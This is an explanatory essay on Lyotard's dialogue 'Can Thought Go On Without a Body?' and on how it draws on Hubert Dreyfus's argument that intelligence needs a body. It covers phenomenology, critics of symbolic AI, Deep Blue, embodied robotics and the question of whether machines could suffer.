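# Lyotard and Dreyfus on whether a thinking machine needs a body

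## Symbolic AI, its critics and the occasion of Lyotard's essay

"Can Thought Go On Without a Body?" is a short philosophical dialogue by Jean-François Lyotard (1924–1998), the French philosopher known for *The Postmodern Condition*. It opens *The Inhuman* (1991), a collection of his talks, and asks whether thinking could outlast the Sun in machines without human bodies. One of its two speakers borrows an objection from Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that the computers of the day could not be intelligent, because intelligence depends on having a body and being involved in a situation. Dreyfus and Lyotard both drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and both were writing about artificial intelligence that worked very differently from today's.

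### Rules applied to symbols

From the 1950s to the 1980s the dominant approach was symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to explicit symbols. For example, a programmer might store the facts that Anna is a parent of Boris and Boris is a parent of Clara, and the rule that if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. The program searches for facts that fit the rule's two conditions, replaces the letters with names, and adds the fact that Anna is a grandparent of Clara. It needs no acquaintance with families to do this, and would go through exactly the same steps if the programmer had typed "K7" for "parent" and "Q2" for "grandparent".

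Most interesting problems can't be solved with a handful of rules, and trying every possibility soon becomes hopeless. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's main book for The New York Review of Books, gave the example of checkers: with five possible moves at each turn, the possibilities twenty moves ahead outnumber the microseconds in a year. Programmers therefore wrote heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising options without guaranteeing a solution. A heuristic saves time, but it is still part of a determinate program, and its author has to find a way to specify what counts as promising. The field's successes and failures depended on such efforts. Vayre (2022) places the first waves of both between the mid-1950s and the early 1990s.

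A neural network, by contrast, is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical connection strengths instead of following hand-written rules. A large language model is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text, and often train further on images, tasks and human ratings. Nobody has to give such a model the rule about grandparents, because it can learn the pattern from the many sentences people write about their families. Andler (2023) describes present-day AI as dominated by deep learning, the current form of the neural-network approach, but adds that the symbolic approach has not disappeared. In the mid-1980s neural networks were only beginning to regain favour, and the philosophical critics of AI were writing mainly about hand-written rules.

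### The back of the house

Someone looking at a house from the street sees only its front, but perceives it as a whole house. If the building turns out to be part of a film set, with only timber props behind the front, a visitor who walks round it will be surprised. The surprise shows that the visitor expected a back, without ever having drawn the conclusion "this house has a back". Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), the founder of phenomenology, used the word "horizon" for what we anticipate in this way whenever we perceive something: the unseen sides of the thing and the indeterminate background against which it stands out.

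One expects the house to have a back, and could turn out to be wrong, without expecting any back in particular. The expectation also extends, more vaguely, to the garden, the neighbouring houses and the ground underfoot. A programmer could store the sentence "houses have backs", but the phenomenologist doubts that any list of such sentences, however long, would amount to a horizon, because a list contains only the items entered on it, whereas a horizon is present without having been itemised. Two of Husserl's successors tied this background more closely to practical life. Martin Heidegger held that we ordinarily meet things as things to use, within a setting of purposes that we seldom notice. Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) gave the perceiver's body a central place, and held that the hidden back of the house belongs to what one sees partly because one could walk round to it.

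Some doubted that such descriptions explained anything. Dreyfus wrote that "we perceive the whole object, even its hidden aspects". Williams replied that this sentence contained at least two plain falsehoods and could not replace a scientific study of why things look solid. His objection is strong against anyone who offers the description as a theory of how vision works, but weaker against a more modest use of phenomenology, which is to record what a theory of perception, or a machine that is to see as we do, would have to account for.

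Lyotard knew the work of Husserl and Merleau-Ponty thirty years before he cited Dreyfus, so he did not need Dreyfus to teach him these ideas. His first book, published in 1954, was a textbook on phenomenology that went through some ten editions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean François Lyotard* (2018). Even then, he concluded that the movement was reactionary because it could not show how economic relations shape what people are conscious of.

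### What the critics said was missing

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumption that being rational means breaking experience into separate elements and handling them by explicit rules. He argued that machines lacked a body and a situation, which together show a person what matters before any rule applies. Dreyfus suggested that detached, logical intelligence may depend on "lower", more involved forms, just as the brain's work may depend on the body's capacity to move. Williams called the key phrases, "derived from" and "guided by", "sheer bluff" until someone worked out what they meant.

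In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that calculation is no substitute for human judgement, and that we ought not to hand certain tasks, such as a judge's or a therapist's, to a machine even if it could perform them. Weizenbaum also held that people know some things only because they have human bodies and because other people have treated them as human. But his conclusion is a moral one about what to delegate, and it would still apply to a machine that had a body.

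In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. The answers may satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but the person understands none of them, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. He thought understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, much as photosynthesis comes from the chemistry of plants. He rejected the proposal that the computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, because the person in the room would simply receive more symbols, some of which happened to come from a camera. For Searle, understanding requires the right kind of biology, or something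 else with equivalent powers, and a body that perceives and acts does not supply this by itself.

Terry Winograd built SHRDLU, one of the most admired symbolic programs, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores, he turned against the idea that such programs understood language. In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty, because what counts as water depends on a background that speakers share and never state. Winograd and Flores also argued that speaking commits the speaker, as a promise does, and that a computer cannot make commitments. Like Dreyfus, they drew on Heidegger, and they also drew on biology, but their argument rests more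 on language and social life than on the body.

Dreyfus was therefore the most useful critic for someone asking about thought and the body, and he is the only one of the four whom Lyotard names in the dialogue.

### From Siegen to *The Inhuman*

Lyotard's acknowledgements trace the dialogue to a recorded seminar session at the Graduiertenkolleg, a doctoral research school, of the University of Siegen in West Germany. The research school's director, the literary scholar Hans Ulrich Gumbrecht, had invited him. A note to the Slovenian translation, *Če lahko mislimo brez telesa*, dates the session to November 1986. The printed text cannot be a plain transcript, since one of the speakers recalls a discussion held "last year at Siegen". Either Lyotard revised the text in 1987 or the remark refers to an earlier meeting.

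Gumbrecht had his own interest in the physical side of thinking. In *The Speed of Beauty*, an interview with Ekman (2006), he recalled the colloquium on "materialities of communication" that he and his friends held in Dubrovnik in spring 1987, and described a lasting fascination with whatever is "not language". In the dialogue, Lyotard answers him in a parenthesis about whether all thought needs some form of inscription, calling him by his nickname, Sepp.

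An English translation by Bruce Boone and Lee Hildreth appeared in the American journal *Discourse*, volume 11, number 1. The acknowledgements in *The Inhuman* date it to 1987, but the library record for Lyotard's *Can Thought Go On Without A Body?* (1988) gives October 1988, pages 74 to 87. The later date is the better one because the record describes the issue itself, down to the month. The Paris publisher Galilée also brought out the French collection, *L'Inhumain*, in 1988. Its version of the chapter is titled "Si l'on peut penser sans corps", and Chatonsky, in *Le non-humain, l’inhumain et les ahumains*, cites it as a place where Lyotard takes up the idea of human life beyond the Earth. The French title means "whether one can think without a body"; only the English title includes the idea of thought *going on*, or surviving. The English book of 1991 reprinted the Boone and Hildreth translation.

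Flammarion published Dreyfus's *Intelligence artificielle* (1984), Rose-Marie Vassallo-Villaneau's French translation of the second American edition, two years before the seminar. It had forewords by Jacques Perriault and Daniel Andler, and the catalogue entry also lists commentaries by Jacques Arsac, Mario Borillo and Jacques Pitrat. Lyotard may well have used this translation, but his dialogue names Dreyfus and summarizes the argument without citing a title, and he could equally have met the argument in English or in conversation.

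Lyotard had already presented related themes to a large public in *Les Immatériaux*, an exhibition he curated with the design theorist Thierry Chaput at the Centre Pompidou in Paris from 28 March to 15 July 1985. Hui and Broeckmann (2015), in *30 Years after Les Immatériaux*, write that more than anything it "performed the disappearance of the body". Visitors put on headphones and walked down a long dark corridor to a "Théâtre du non-corps", a theatre of the non-body, whose five dioramas contained no actors. Further on, one site displayed the heuristics of computer chess, and another projected a documentary on the birth and death of stars. The exhibition therefore included the missing body, calculating machines and the death of stars a year and a half before Siegen, but only the dialogue joined them in a single argument.

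### HE, SHE and the death of the Sun

The dialogue consists of two long speeches, headed HE and SHE. HE speaks first and addresses "you philosophers" as an outsider, impatient with people who prefer questions that have no answers. SHE replies as one of the philosophers and talks to him of "your machines". Lyotard divided his thoughts between the two voices and let each concede points to the other, so SHE should not be read as Lyotard and HE as his opponent. SHE's speech contains the parenthesis to Gumbrecht, which plainly carries over Lyotard's own part in the seminar. But HE sets out the objection from Dreyfus and Husserl, and the philosophy HE mocks, with its "interminable difference", sounds a good deal like that of Lyotard and his Paris contemporaries.

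HE begins by saying that the Sun will explode in 4.5 billion years, and compares it to a man in his early forties who can expect to live to eighty. (Astronomers expect it to swell into a red giant rather than explode, and to make the Earth uninhabitable long before the end, but the argument depends only on the Sun's eventual death.) HE calls the Sun's death the "sole serious question to face humanity today". When a person dies, others remain who can mourn the death and think about it, and even a nuclear war might leave a survivor to tell the story. After the Sun dies, nobody will be left to know that it happened. For those who refuse to accept this end, HE sees only one task, which is to make thinking possible under conditions that are no longer those of life on Earth. HE thinks this task already drives research in fields from genetics to nuclear physics.

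HE describes the task in computing terms. The human body is the hardware of thought and human language is its software, and the problem is to find hardware that can run this software without depending on the Earth. In the dialogue, "without a body" therefore means only without the living terrestrial organism we call the human body, and HE says explicitly that it does not mean without hardware.

The plan can succeed only if intelligence can be detached from the body that carries it, a thesis called separability. HE credits the thesis to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, again without citing a text. Putnam had argued in the 1960s that a mental state is defined by the role it plays among a creature's inputs, outputs and other states, so that beings made of quite different materials could share it. He later gave the view up. The grandparent rule is separable in this sense, because a clerk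 with a pencil and a box of index cards can apply it as correctly as a computer can. This doesn't settle whether everything we call thinking resembles the grandparent rule. HE needs it to, yet ends by reporting "convincing grounds" for rejecting separability. The grounds, which HE takes from Dreyfus, are that thought both runs on a body and works the way a perceiving body does. SHE begins from that conclusion, remarks that it should leave philosophers satisfied, and then asks whether the machines will be able to suffer.

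## Dreyfus's argument that intelligence needs a body

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argues that intelligence needs a body in chapters 7 to 9, which cover perception, the situations people find themselves in, and human needs. He begins with Descartes, who concluded that people must have immaterial souls because reason can cope with any occasion, whereas a machine would need a separate device for each kind. Dreyfus replies that a modern computer has so many possible states that this argument no longer proves much. He suggests that what distinguishes people from machines may be "an involved, self-moving, material body" rather than an immaterial soul.

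The suggestion was worth considering in 1972 because AI programs did well at logic, which philosophers had long regarded as the highest human ability, but badly at recognising patterns, which animals do without effort.

### Seeing the whole before the parts

A hazy film on an apple looks like dust to someone who believes the apple is wax, and like moisture to someone who believes it is fresh. Dreyfus concludes that what we take the whole object to be affects how its details look, so we do not perceive it by adding up neutral details. Likewise, listeners hear identical sound waves as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect. Dreyfus quotes the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who reported that machines could distinguish 20 to 100 sound patterns by measuring their features. With more than that, the patterns crowded together and the method failed.

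Someone who expects water but drinks milk by mistake at first tastes neither, only something confusing. Dreyfus asks why the drinker then guesses "milk" and not "gasoline", and answers that the meal has already narrowed what to expect. Husserl called this kind of setting the outer horizon, and the unseen sides of a thing, such as the back of a house, its inner horizon. A program of the time had to take up each piece of information explicitly or not at all, so it could not keep anything in the background, "ignored without being excluded".

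Husserl had described all this, but Dreyfus thinks he was wrong to locate the anticipation in the mind. Husserl called the meaning through which we perceive something as a house, or as milk, the "noema". On Dreyfus's reading, the noema is like a program in that it exists in the mind independently of the experience it organises. If that were so, a programmer could hope to write it down and give it to a computer. Merleau-Ponty located the anticipation in the body instead. A person following a rhythm is physically ready for the next beat, and cannot inspect this readiness apart from following the rhythm. Nor can one define the beats separately and then apply the rhythm to them, since a beat is syncopated only within a rhythm. Similarly, Dreyfus says that people learning to drive or dance follow rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over, and he denies that the rules have simply become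 unconscious.

Dreyfus argues that the body makes three contributions that no program of the day could match. First, it supplies an anticipation that is only partly definite. A listener expects something of a certain sort, which is more than a fixed set of alternatives but less than anything at all. Second, this anticipation is global. It gives the details their meaning, and the details in turn reshape it. Third, it transfers between senses and limbs. A person can recognise a rough surface by hand, foot or sight, whereas a program would have needed separate lists of features for touch and sight, and a procedure for comparing them.

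Dreyfus applies the same reasoning to movement. Two points that are close together in space can require very different movements to reach. For example, we don't scratch our backs by extending the movement we use to scratch an ear. Programmers who wanted to control a mechanical arm had to calculate how to get around such discontinuities, but a child whose random thrashing happens to reach something satisfying can just repeat the movement. A scientist may describe that movement with laws, but this does not show that the child used them.

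### The death of the jockey's mother

Bodily skill may explain how people handle what is in front of them, but they also have to know which facts are relevant to what they are doing. The weight of a chess piece never matters to a player choosing a move, but it may matter to someone making chess sets. The relevance problem, Dreyfus argues, is that a program cannot permanently discard any fact, because any fact could matter for some purpose, and it cannot check them all.

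Dreyfus's main example is a bet on a horse race, which the philosopher Charles Taylor developed further. Bettors usually consider the horse's age, its past performance, its jockey and the competition. He concedes that a program restricted to such facts might do better than the average bettor. But suppose a bettor reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother died yesterday, knows that this jockey takes such things hard, and for once bets against what the usual facts suggest. To do the same, a program would need to store the fact that people often do less than their best just after a close relative dies, and retrieve it at the right moment.

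Taylor considers how it might do so. The programmer could label facts that are useful for betting on horses, but would hardly think to label this one, which bears on countless other activities. The program could retrieve everything it has stored about jockeys, men and horses, but this would bring up facts about centaurs. It could test each retrieved fact for its effect on the race, but then it would have to work out the consequences of the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher in another city. Such facts are endless, and if the programmer cuts the list short to save time, the program will sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

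According to Taylor and Dreyfus, the bettor, unlike the program, never goes through this list. He wants to pick a winner, and he has a general grasp of what it is to strain for something and how bad news can affect a person. He therefore sees the race as a risky undertaking, in which a death in the family stands out as a danger. Taylor adds that the bettor needs no separate step to connect his purpose with the facts, because having a purpose "just is being aware of this situation in a certain light". Like the phenomenologists' description of the house, this account doesn't explain how a brain, or anything else, produces such an awareness.

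### Needs that become definite when we meet them

An engineer might try to repair the program by giving it a list of goals and their priorities. In chapter 9 Dreyfus answers that a program would use this list only at intervals, to score alternatives it had already identified, whereas a person's concerns constantly affect what that person notices as an alternative.

He also denies that people carry such a list inside them. We often feel restless without knowing what would help, and find out only when something does. His example is a man who falls in love with a woman. Before they met, he did not need her in particular. Now he does, and he looks back on himself as someone who had lacked her all along. Dreyfus calls this "creative discovery", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Samuel Todes. The man's need was real beforehand but indefinite, so nobody could have entered it correctly in a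 table of goals.

The psychologist N. S. Sutherland called hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because one can imagine an intelligent system that lacks them. Dreyfus replies that these needs, directly or indirectly, give us our sense of the task at hand and of what is significant. This is persuasive about human beings, but Sutherland was speaking of intelligence in general, and a system with quite different concerns might still sort its own world into what matters and what doesn't. Dreyfus also says that a Martian who shared no human purposes would be as helpless on Earth as the computer. If so, a system needs something like our concerns to find its way about in our world, but it doesn't follow that it needs them to be intelligent.

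### The limits of the claim

Dreyfus argues against symbolic AI, in which a digital computer runs explicit heuristic rules. Putting such a computer in a robot does not help, and he says his argument covers "even one on wheels which can operate manipulators". A camera would only give the rules more separate facts to work on. But he sees no reason in principle why one could not construct "an artificial embodied agent" from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He doesn't say how similar they must be, though he suspects that the nervous system works more like an analogue device, in which forces settle into balance, than like a set of switches. His argument therefore rules out one method of building minds, but leaves open whether another method or material would work.

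### Papert's attack

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Marvin Minsky at MIT's AI laboratory, had attacked Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), four years before the book came out. He was answering Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and later articles, but Dreyfus reused much of this material in the book. For instance, Dreyfus had doubted that a robot arm could finish its calculations in time to play ping-pong. Papert replied that this was a routine question for engineers, that the laboratory had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change, and that the same robot had already caught a thrown ball. Dreyfus kept the ping-pong example in the 1972 book.

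Papert also accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", saying that he credited people with access to an infinity of facts and then faulted computers for lacking it, although every bettor sometimes overlooks the fact that decides a race. Dreyfus partly answers this in the book, where he grants that human bettors are "no more omniscient than machines" and compares the program with a person "to whom the same information was available". He still has to explain how a person notices that a fact they already know matters to the race, but his argument doesn't require that person to be infallible.

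Papert also charged that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine a procedure as evidence that none exists. Dreyfus had argued that if the meaning of each word depends on the context, and the context depends on the words, a program would have to determine all of them before it could determine any. Papert offered the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone gives x or y, but adding them gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Mutual dependence is therefore no obstacle in itself. The example is less telling about ordinary conversation, where nobody has specified exactly how the words and the context depend on each other.

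Papert noted that Dreyfus gave two reasons for human superiority, bodies and special forms of information processing, and concentrated on the second. But his warning against introspection also applies to Dreyfus's chapters on the body. Papert wrote that his sight of a clear blue sky "contains no sign of the discrete mosaic of my retina", and by the same reasoning a skilled driver's experience may contain no sign of the rules the driver's brain is using. Gill (2019), in *From judgment to calculation*, reports a similar objection from Massimo Negrotti, who suggests that intuition may be the brain applying rules very fast in the background. Dreyfus's reply is that anyone who believes in unconscious rules must either produce evidence, of which he saw none, or admit to assuming that all orderly behaviour follows rules. It is fair to ask for evidence, but our failure to notice unconscious rules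 is not evidence against them, because we would not expect to notice them.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus lost a chess game in 1967 to a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and his opponents liked to say that he had earlier declared good computer chess impossible. Martin and Williams (2025) checked the record in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* and found that he never said no computer could beat a ten-year-old. He wrote in a 1965 report that one particular program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and journalists later turned this into a prediction. In the same report he accepted that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, as those of chess are. He was much less hopeful about practice, and a table in the report places chess among "uncomputable games". In 1997, the day after IBM's Deep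 Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus said on television that he had always thought championship chess possible in principle. That was true, but it left out his pessimism about practice.

Martin and Williams trace Dreyfus's pessimism about computer chess to an argument by elimination. A computer might follow every line of play to the end, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10^120 possible games, which would occupy a machine running at one megahertz for 10^90 years. It might instead use a shortcut like the one for nim. In nim, players take turns removing matches from any one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can force a win by writing the number of matches in each row in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the player would take two matches from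 the row of 3, leaving 001, 100 and 101. Nobody had found such a shortcut for chess, though Dreyfus offered no general argument that none exists. Finally, the computer might use heuristics to pick out promising moves. Dreyfus expected this to fail because experts know when to break a rule of thumb and cannot turn that knowledge into further rules.

Deep Blue used something Dreyfus had not considered, a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position from one of these games came up, the program looked up which move the player had chosen, how the game had ended, how often others had made the same choice and how highly those players ranked. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played one without further search. The grandmasters never had to explain their moves, because the program drew on their skill through the record of their games. Martin and Williams see a similarity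 to recent generative AI.

This refutes one step in Dreyfus's argument. Even if experts cannot put their skill into rules, a machine that follows rules can still use that skill by applying its rules to examples of it. Deep Blue also relied on fast search and on heuristics for pruning it, so it could beat a grandmaster without playing as grandmasters do. But Dreyfus could still be right about how human players think. Chess is also an easy test of the relevance problem, because its rules fix in advance everything that could matter to the choice of a move, whereas nothing fixes in advance what could matter to the racing bettor.

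### From bodily skill to staying alive

In March 1986 Dreyfus gave a talk at MIT's AI laboratory, which had long been hostile to him, on why its researchers should study Heidegger. That year Rodney Brooks, a roboticist there, published a criticism of robots that planned their movements from an internal model of the world. Brooks's own robots, described in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), had no central model. They ran several activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and movement, and they worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. A robot that keeps checking its sensors does not have to work out which stored facts are out of date. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks described such robots as "situated" and "embodied", and as closer to biology than to what people usually called AI.

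Oren Etzioni objected, in *Intelligence without Robots*, that AI research could do without robots. A program can act in an operating system or a database, which is also a real environment, and experiments there are cheaper. Etzioni kept Brooks's idea of a complete agent at work in a world but dropped the physical body. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, called Brooks's approach an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. Because they did not learn and what counted as relevant never changed, he argued, Brooks had avoided the relevance problem without solving it.

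Dreyfus found a better model in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. In Freeman's account, a hungry rabbit sniffs about until it finds food, and the connections in its brain then grow stronger depending on how well the result satisfied its need. When the rabbit later meets a similar smell, activity across the whole olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first receives smells) settles into a stable pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern corresponds to what the smell means for the rabbit, such as something to eat, and each new lesson slightly alters all the other patterns. The rabbit therefore doesn't need to search through stored facts about carrots, because past experience has already changed how a carrot smells to it. Dreyfus admitted that the horse-race bettor's ability to see the relevance of almost anything "seems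 magical", but thought that learning of Freeman's kind could remove the mystery. Freeman's evidence concerns only rabbits and smells, though, and is far from showing how a bettor sees that an obituary is relevant to a race.

Dreyfus did not object to Freeman programming his model on a digital computer, but he thought the simulated brain lacked a body to serve. He argued that things are significant to us because of our needs, our size, our ways of moving and our culture. A program would therefore have to include a model of a body very much like ours, with its desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought such a model had no chance of being built. He gives little argument for this forecast about engineering. His emphasis had changed since his 1972 book, where needs came last, after perception and skill. He now thought that needs decided whether the whole project could succeed.

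The neuroscientist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch went further and asked why a body has needs at all. Their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991) introduced an approach they called enaction. They held that a mind brings forth a world through what its body does, rather than forming a picture of a world that is already there. Like Dreyfus, they drew on phenomenology, but according to Phenomenological Reviews, Thompson later acknowledged that the original book had not done justice to Husserl's work on lived experience. That is also a reason for caution about Dreyfus's sharp contrast between Husserl and Merleau-Ponty.

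As the approach developed, it came to centre on the living organism. *Enaction* (Stewart, Gapenne and Di Paolo, 2010) presents cognition as grounded in a living organism's interactions with its environment. *Mind in life* (Thompson, 2007) gives a chapter to autopoiesis, or self-production, the idea that a living thing continually makes its own parts. A cell's chemical reactions, for instance, produce the membrane that holds them together, and the cell dies if this process stops. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it helps to keep the process going. Nothing is good for a chess program in this way, and losing a game does it no harm.

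The argument from skill and the argument from survival set different requirements for a machine. An engineer could meet the first by building a robot that catches balls, recognises silk by touch and finds its way around a strange town. The same robot might still not meet the second, because an animal must keep itself alive, whereas the robot can spend a year with a flat battery and work as well as before once recharged.

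## What Lyotard takes from Dreyfus and what he adds

Lyotard's first speaker, HE, also starts from survival, but he means the survival of thinking, and he gives living organisms no special claim to it. HE argues that living things are already technical devices. Even a microscopic alga takes in information about its surroundings, keeps what is useful and acts on it in ways that help it survive. Humans do the same with a larger memory and with language, which HE calls recursive because it lets people treat their own rules of thinking as information. A chess player, for instance, can notice that a rule of thumb keeps losing games and change it. On this account, philosophy is only the most elaborate case of thinking about one's own thinking, and it still depends on a body that has to breathe and eat. HE sees no obstacle in principle to a different body that draws energy from sources found throughout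 the cosmos. The difficulty lies in the software, and here HE turns to Dreyfus.

### Judging without a rule

HE admits that the programs of the day are much weaker than an ordinary human brain, and that better ones will probably come. But he reports an objection to the whole approach. In one paragraph, Lyotard condenses Dreyfus's points about the racing bettor and the half-definite expectation into the claim that people cope with ambiguous data and can tell what is important without listing everything.

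Lyotard then compares this way of thinking with Immanuel Kant's reflective judgement. An official who checks whether an applicant is over eighteen uses determinate judgement, because he already has a rule and only needs to apply it. A composer who hears that a chord is wrong, tries others and stops at one that sounds right may have no rule at all. She may find one later by asking what the rejected chords had in common, or she may never find one. Her judgement is reflective, because she judges the particular case first and looks for the rule afterwards. She can be wrong and can get better at it, so she isn't merely guessing.

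Dreyfus gives Kant the opposite role, placing him in the tradition that led to symbolic AI because Kant thought of the mind as applying rules to otherwise unstructured experience. The two uses are compatible because Dreyfus is thinking of Kant's account of how concepts organise experience, whereas reflective judgement comes from the later *Critique of Judgement*, which deals with beauty and living things. HE therefore finds an ally for Dreyfus inside the tradition Dreyfus was attacking, and extends the case from perception and practical skill to the making of something new.

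HE concludes that thought is analogical. The mind finds its way among ideas as the eye finds its way about a scene, by following likenesses ("just as this, so that") rather than a program's rules ("if this, then that"). Someone who once comforted a bereaved friend may draw on that experience when another friend loses a job. The person has no rule for how losing a job resembles a death, and discovers the resemblance and its limits during the conversation. HE infers that anyone who wants a machine to do more than reason logically should take the body as the model.

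HE says that thought proceeds "only analogically", which is too strong. People also prove theorems and fill in tax forms, and HE has just said that they can attend purely to rules, as in logic and mathematics. Dreyfus more carefully accepts that people sometimes work through a problem step by step like a digital computer, but thinks they do so within a wider grasp of the problem. SHE also accepts that combining symbols can have a lot to do with thought, provided the thinker is still looking for the rule.

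HE's analogy also doesn't fully support his rejection of separability. If thinking works the way a perceiving body does, then anything organised in that way might think, whatever its material. Putnam could have accepted this. The analogy is a reason to doubt that a program with no body at all could think, but it doesn't show that thought needs a human organism. SHE seems to see this, because the body she wants to send away from the Earth is both natural and artificial.

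### Binary logic and Minsky's frames

HE blurs Dreyfus's argument in two places. In one, he blames the failure of thinking machines on "binary logic", which he traces to Boole's algebra, Turing's machine and Shannon's theory of information, among other sources. But Dreyfus's objection does not depend on binary. He points out that a digital machine may equally well use dials with ten positions. A decimal computer that applied fixed rules to a fixed list of facts would overlook the obituary just as a binary one would. Dreyfus is partly to blame for the confusion, because he also wrote that indeterminate needs "cannot be simulated on a digital machine", which passes through a series of determinate states.

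If binary circuits were at fault, no program could succeed on an ordinary computer, but if the fault lies in explicit rules and determinate facts, a program that works without them might. This is why Dreyfus, in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), could welcome neural networks as an alternative to symbolic AI, even though researchers simulated them on digital computers.

HE's other mistake is to cite Husserl's noema and Marvin Minsky's "frames" with approval, as names for the field of expectation that orients thought. Dreyfus also saw the resemblance between the two ideas, but he had criticised both and counted the resemblance against them. Minsky's frame is a data structure for a typical situation, such as a birthday party. It lists the essential features and the details that a program should assume by default. Frames were therefore an attempt to rescue symbolic AI from the relevance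 problem.

Minsky suggested, for example, that a program could recognise an unconventional chair by its function, as "something one can sit on". In a 1979 introduction, Dreyfus replied that this description does not even distinguish chairs from saddles, thrones and toilets. People understand chairs through their use and their connection with tables, meals and tired legs, and chairs would not be for sitting on if our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's. For toy chairs, and chairs too delicate to use, Minsky wanted the program to consider whether the context involved play or art. Dreyfus asked what features would identify play or art. A program that relies on frames must first work out which frame applies, and if it needs another frame to do this, it must work out how to choose that one too.

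HE goes on to say that thought selects what it needs without criteria fixed in advance, but a frame consists of exactly such criteria. His argument still holds, because he needs only the idea of expectation, not Minsky's way of programming it. But a reader who took the reference at face value might think Minsky had already built what HE says programs lack. Lyotard has HE call himself a layman, so the errors could be the character's rather than Lyotard's. If so, it is odd that SHE never corrects them and herself calls bodiless thought a "poor binarized ghost".

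### A machine in its data

SHE accepts the analogy with perception and takes it further. Someone who recognises an object never has a complete description of it, because there is always more to see and a later look may overturn the identification. SHE finds the same in writing. A writer gropes towards a meaning as phrases suggest other phrases, and stopping only suspends the search, perhaps for a lifetime. SHE concludes that a machine could draw real analogies only if it were placed among its data "just as the eye is in the visual field". An eye always sees from somewhere, and it half-sees what surrounds the thing it is looking at. A program that receives a finished table of measurements is not in this position, even if it draws the right conclusions from the table. For SHE, it is not enough to simulate the results of seeing or writing.

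The passage owes much to Merleau-Ponty, as the philosopher Bert Olivier argued in a 2002 article on the two thinkers. In Olivier's reading, perception and analogy both move constantly between what is in focus and what is blurred, searching and recognising, and memory and anticipation. Roderick (2025), in *Suffering Thinking Machines*, quotes Olivier and adds a contrast with self-driving cars. A car, he writes, plots incoming data and makes weighted guesses about objects, whereas an animal perceives by moving through the space it perceives. But a self-driving car also changes what its sensors detect by moving, so the contrast must depend on something else, perhaps on whether the surroundings matter to whatever is moving through them.

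SHE does not know whether anyone could build such a machine, and wonders whether it is consistent to program an experience that defies programs. She tells HE to try, then raises a different worry.

### Whether the machines will suffer

SHE says that thinking and suffering overlap, and her first example is a Japanese warrior-artist practising calligraphy. To find the right stroke, the artist has to suspend his ordinary intentions and comfortable bodily habits. An actor does the same to find the right tone and gesture. The result comes to them without their picking it from a set of options, but they have to lose something they had enjoyed possessing.

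Thinking requires the same restraint because we always start from what people have already thought and said. A translator may have a dictionary word that nearly fits. Using it would be comfortable, but she holds it back, with no guarantee that a better word exists and no rule for finding one. Lyotard has SHE describe this state as "wanting not to want". It differs from Descartes's plan to clear away all his opinions and start again, because the translator keeps her whole language and leaves only the choice of one word open.

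SHE also mentions what Freud called working-through, which the next chapter of *The Inhuman* explains by contrasting it with remembering. A patient who tries to remember looks for the hidden cause of the trouble as a detective looks for a culprit. Lyotard thinks this search can be part of the pattern the patient wants to escape, as when Oedipus investigates a crime and turns out to be the criminal. In working-through, the patient has no culprit in mind and keeps attending to something that old prejudices and present plans conceal. SHE wants machines that can do this, so their memory would have to be a burden to them, because "otherwise why would they ever start thinking?"

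It is unclear whether such a machine would have to feel anything. Roderick understands suffering chiefly as an experience of time, in which the thinker waits for a thought that has not yet come. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 how a refrigerator is like an integer, and it answered without hesitation that both are containers that hold something constant. He thought this at least as good as any answer he could have given, but he argues that a true thinking machine would have to feel itself waiting among the possible connections. The quick answer is weak evidence that the program did not suffer, since its speed depends partly on the computer that runs it, and a slow answer would not show that it had suffered.

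If suffering means only a delay in which several possibilities stay open, an engineer could easily supply it by making a program withhold its first answer. If it means felt discomfort, SHE has to show that the discomfort contributes something, because a program might reject its first answers without feeling any. She foresees this reply but only calls it "hardly credible".

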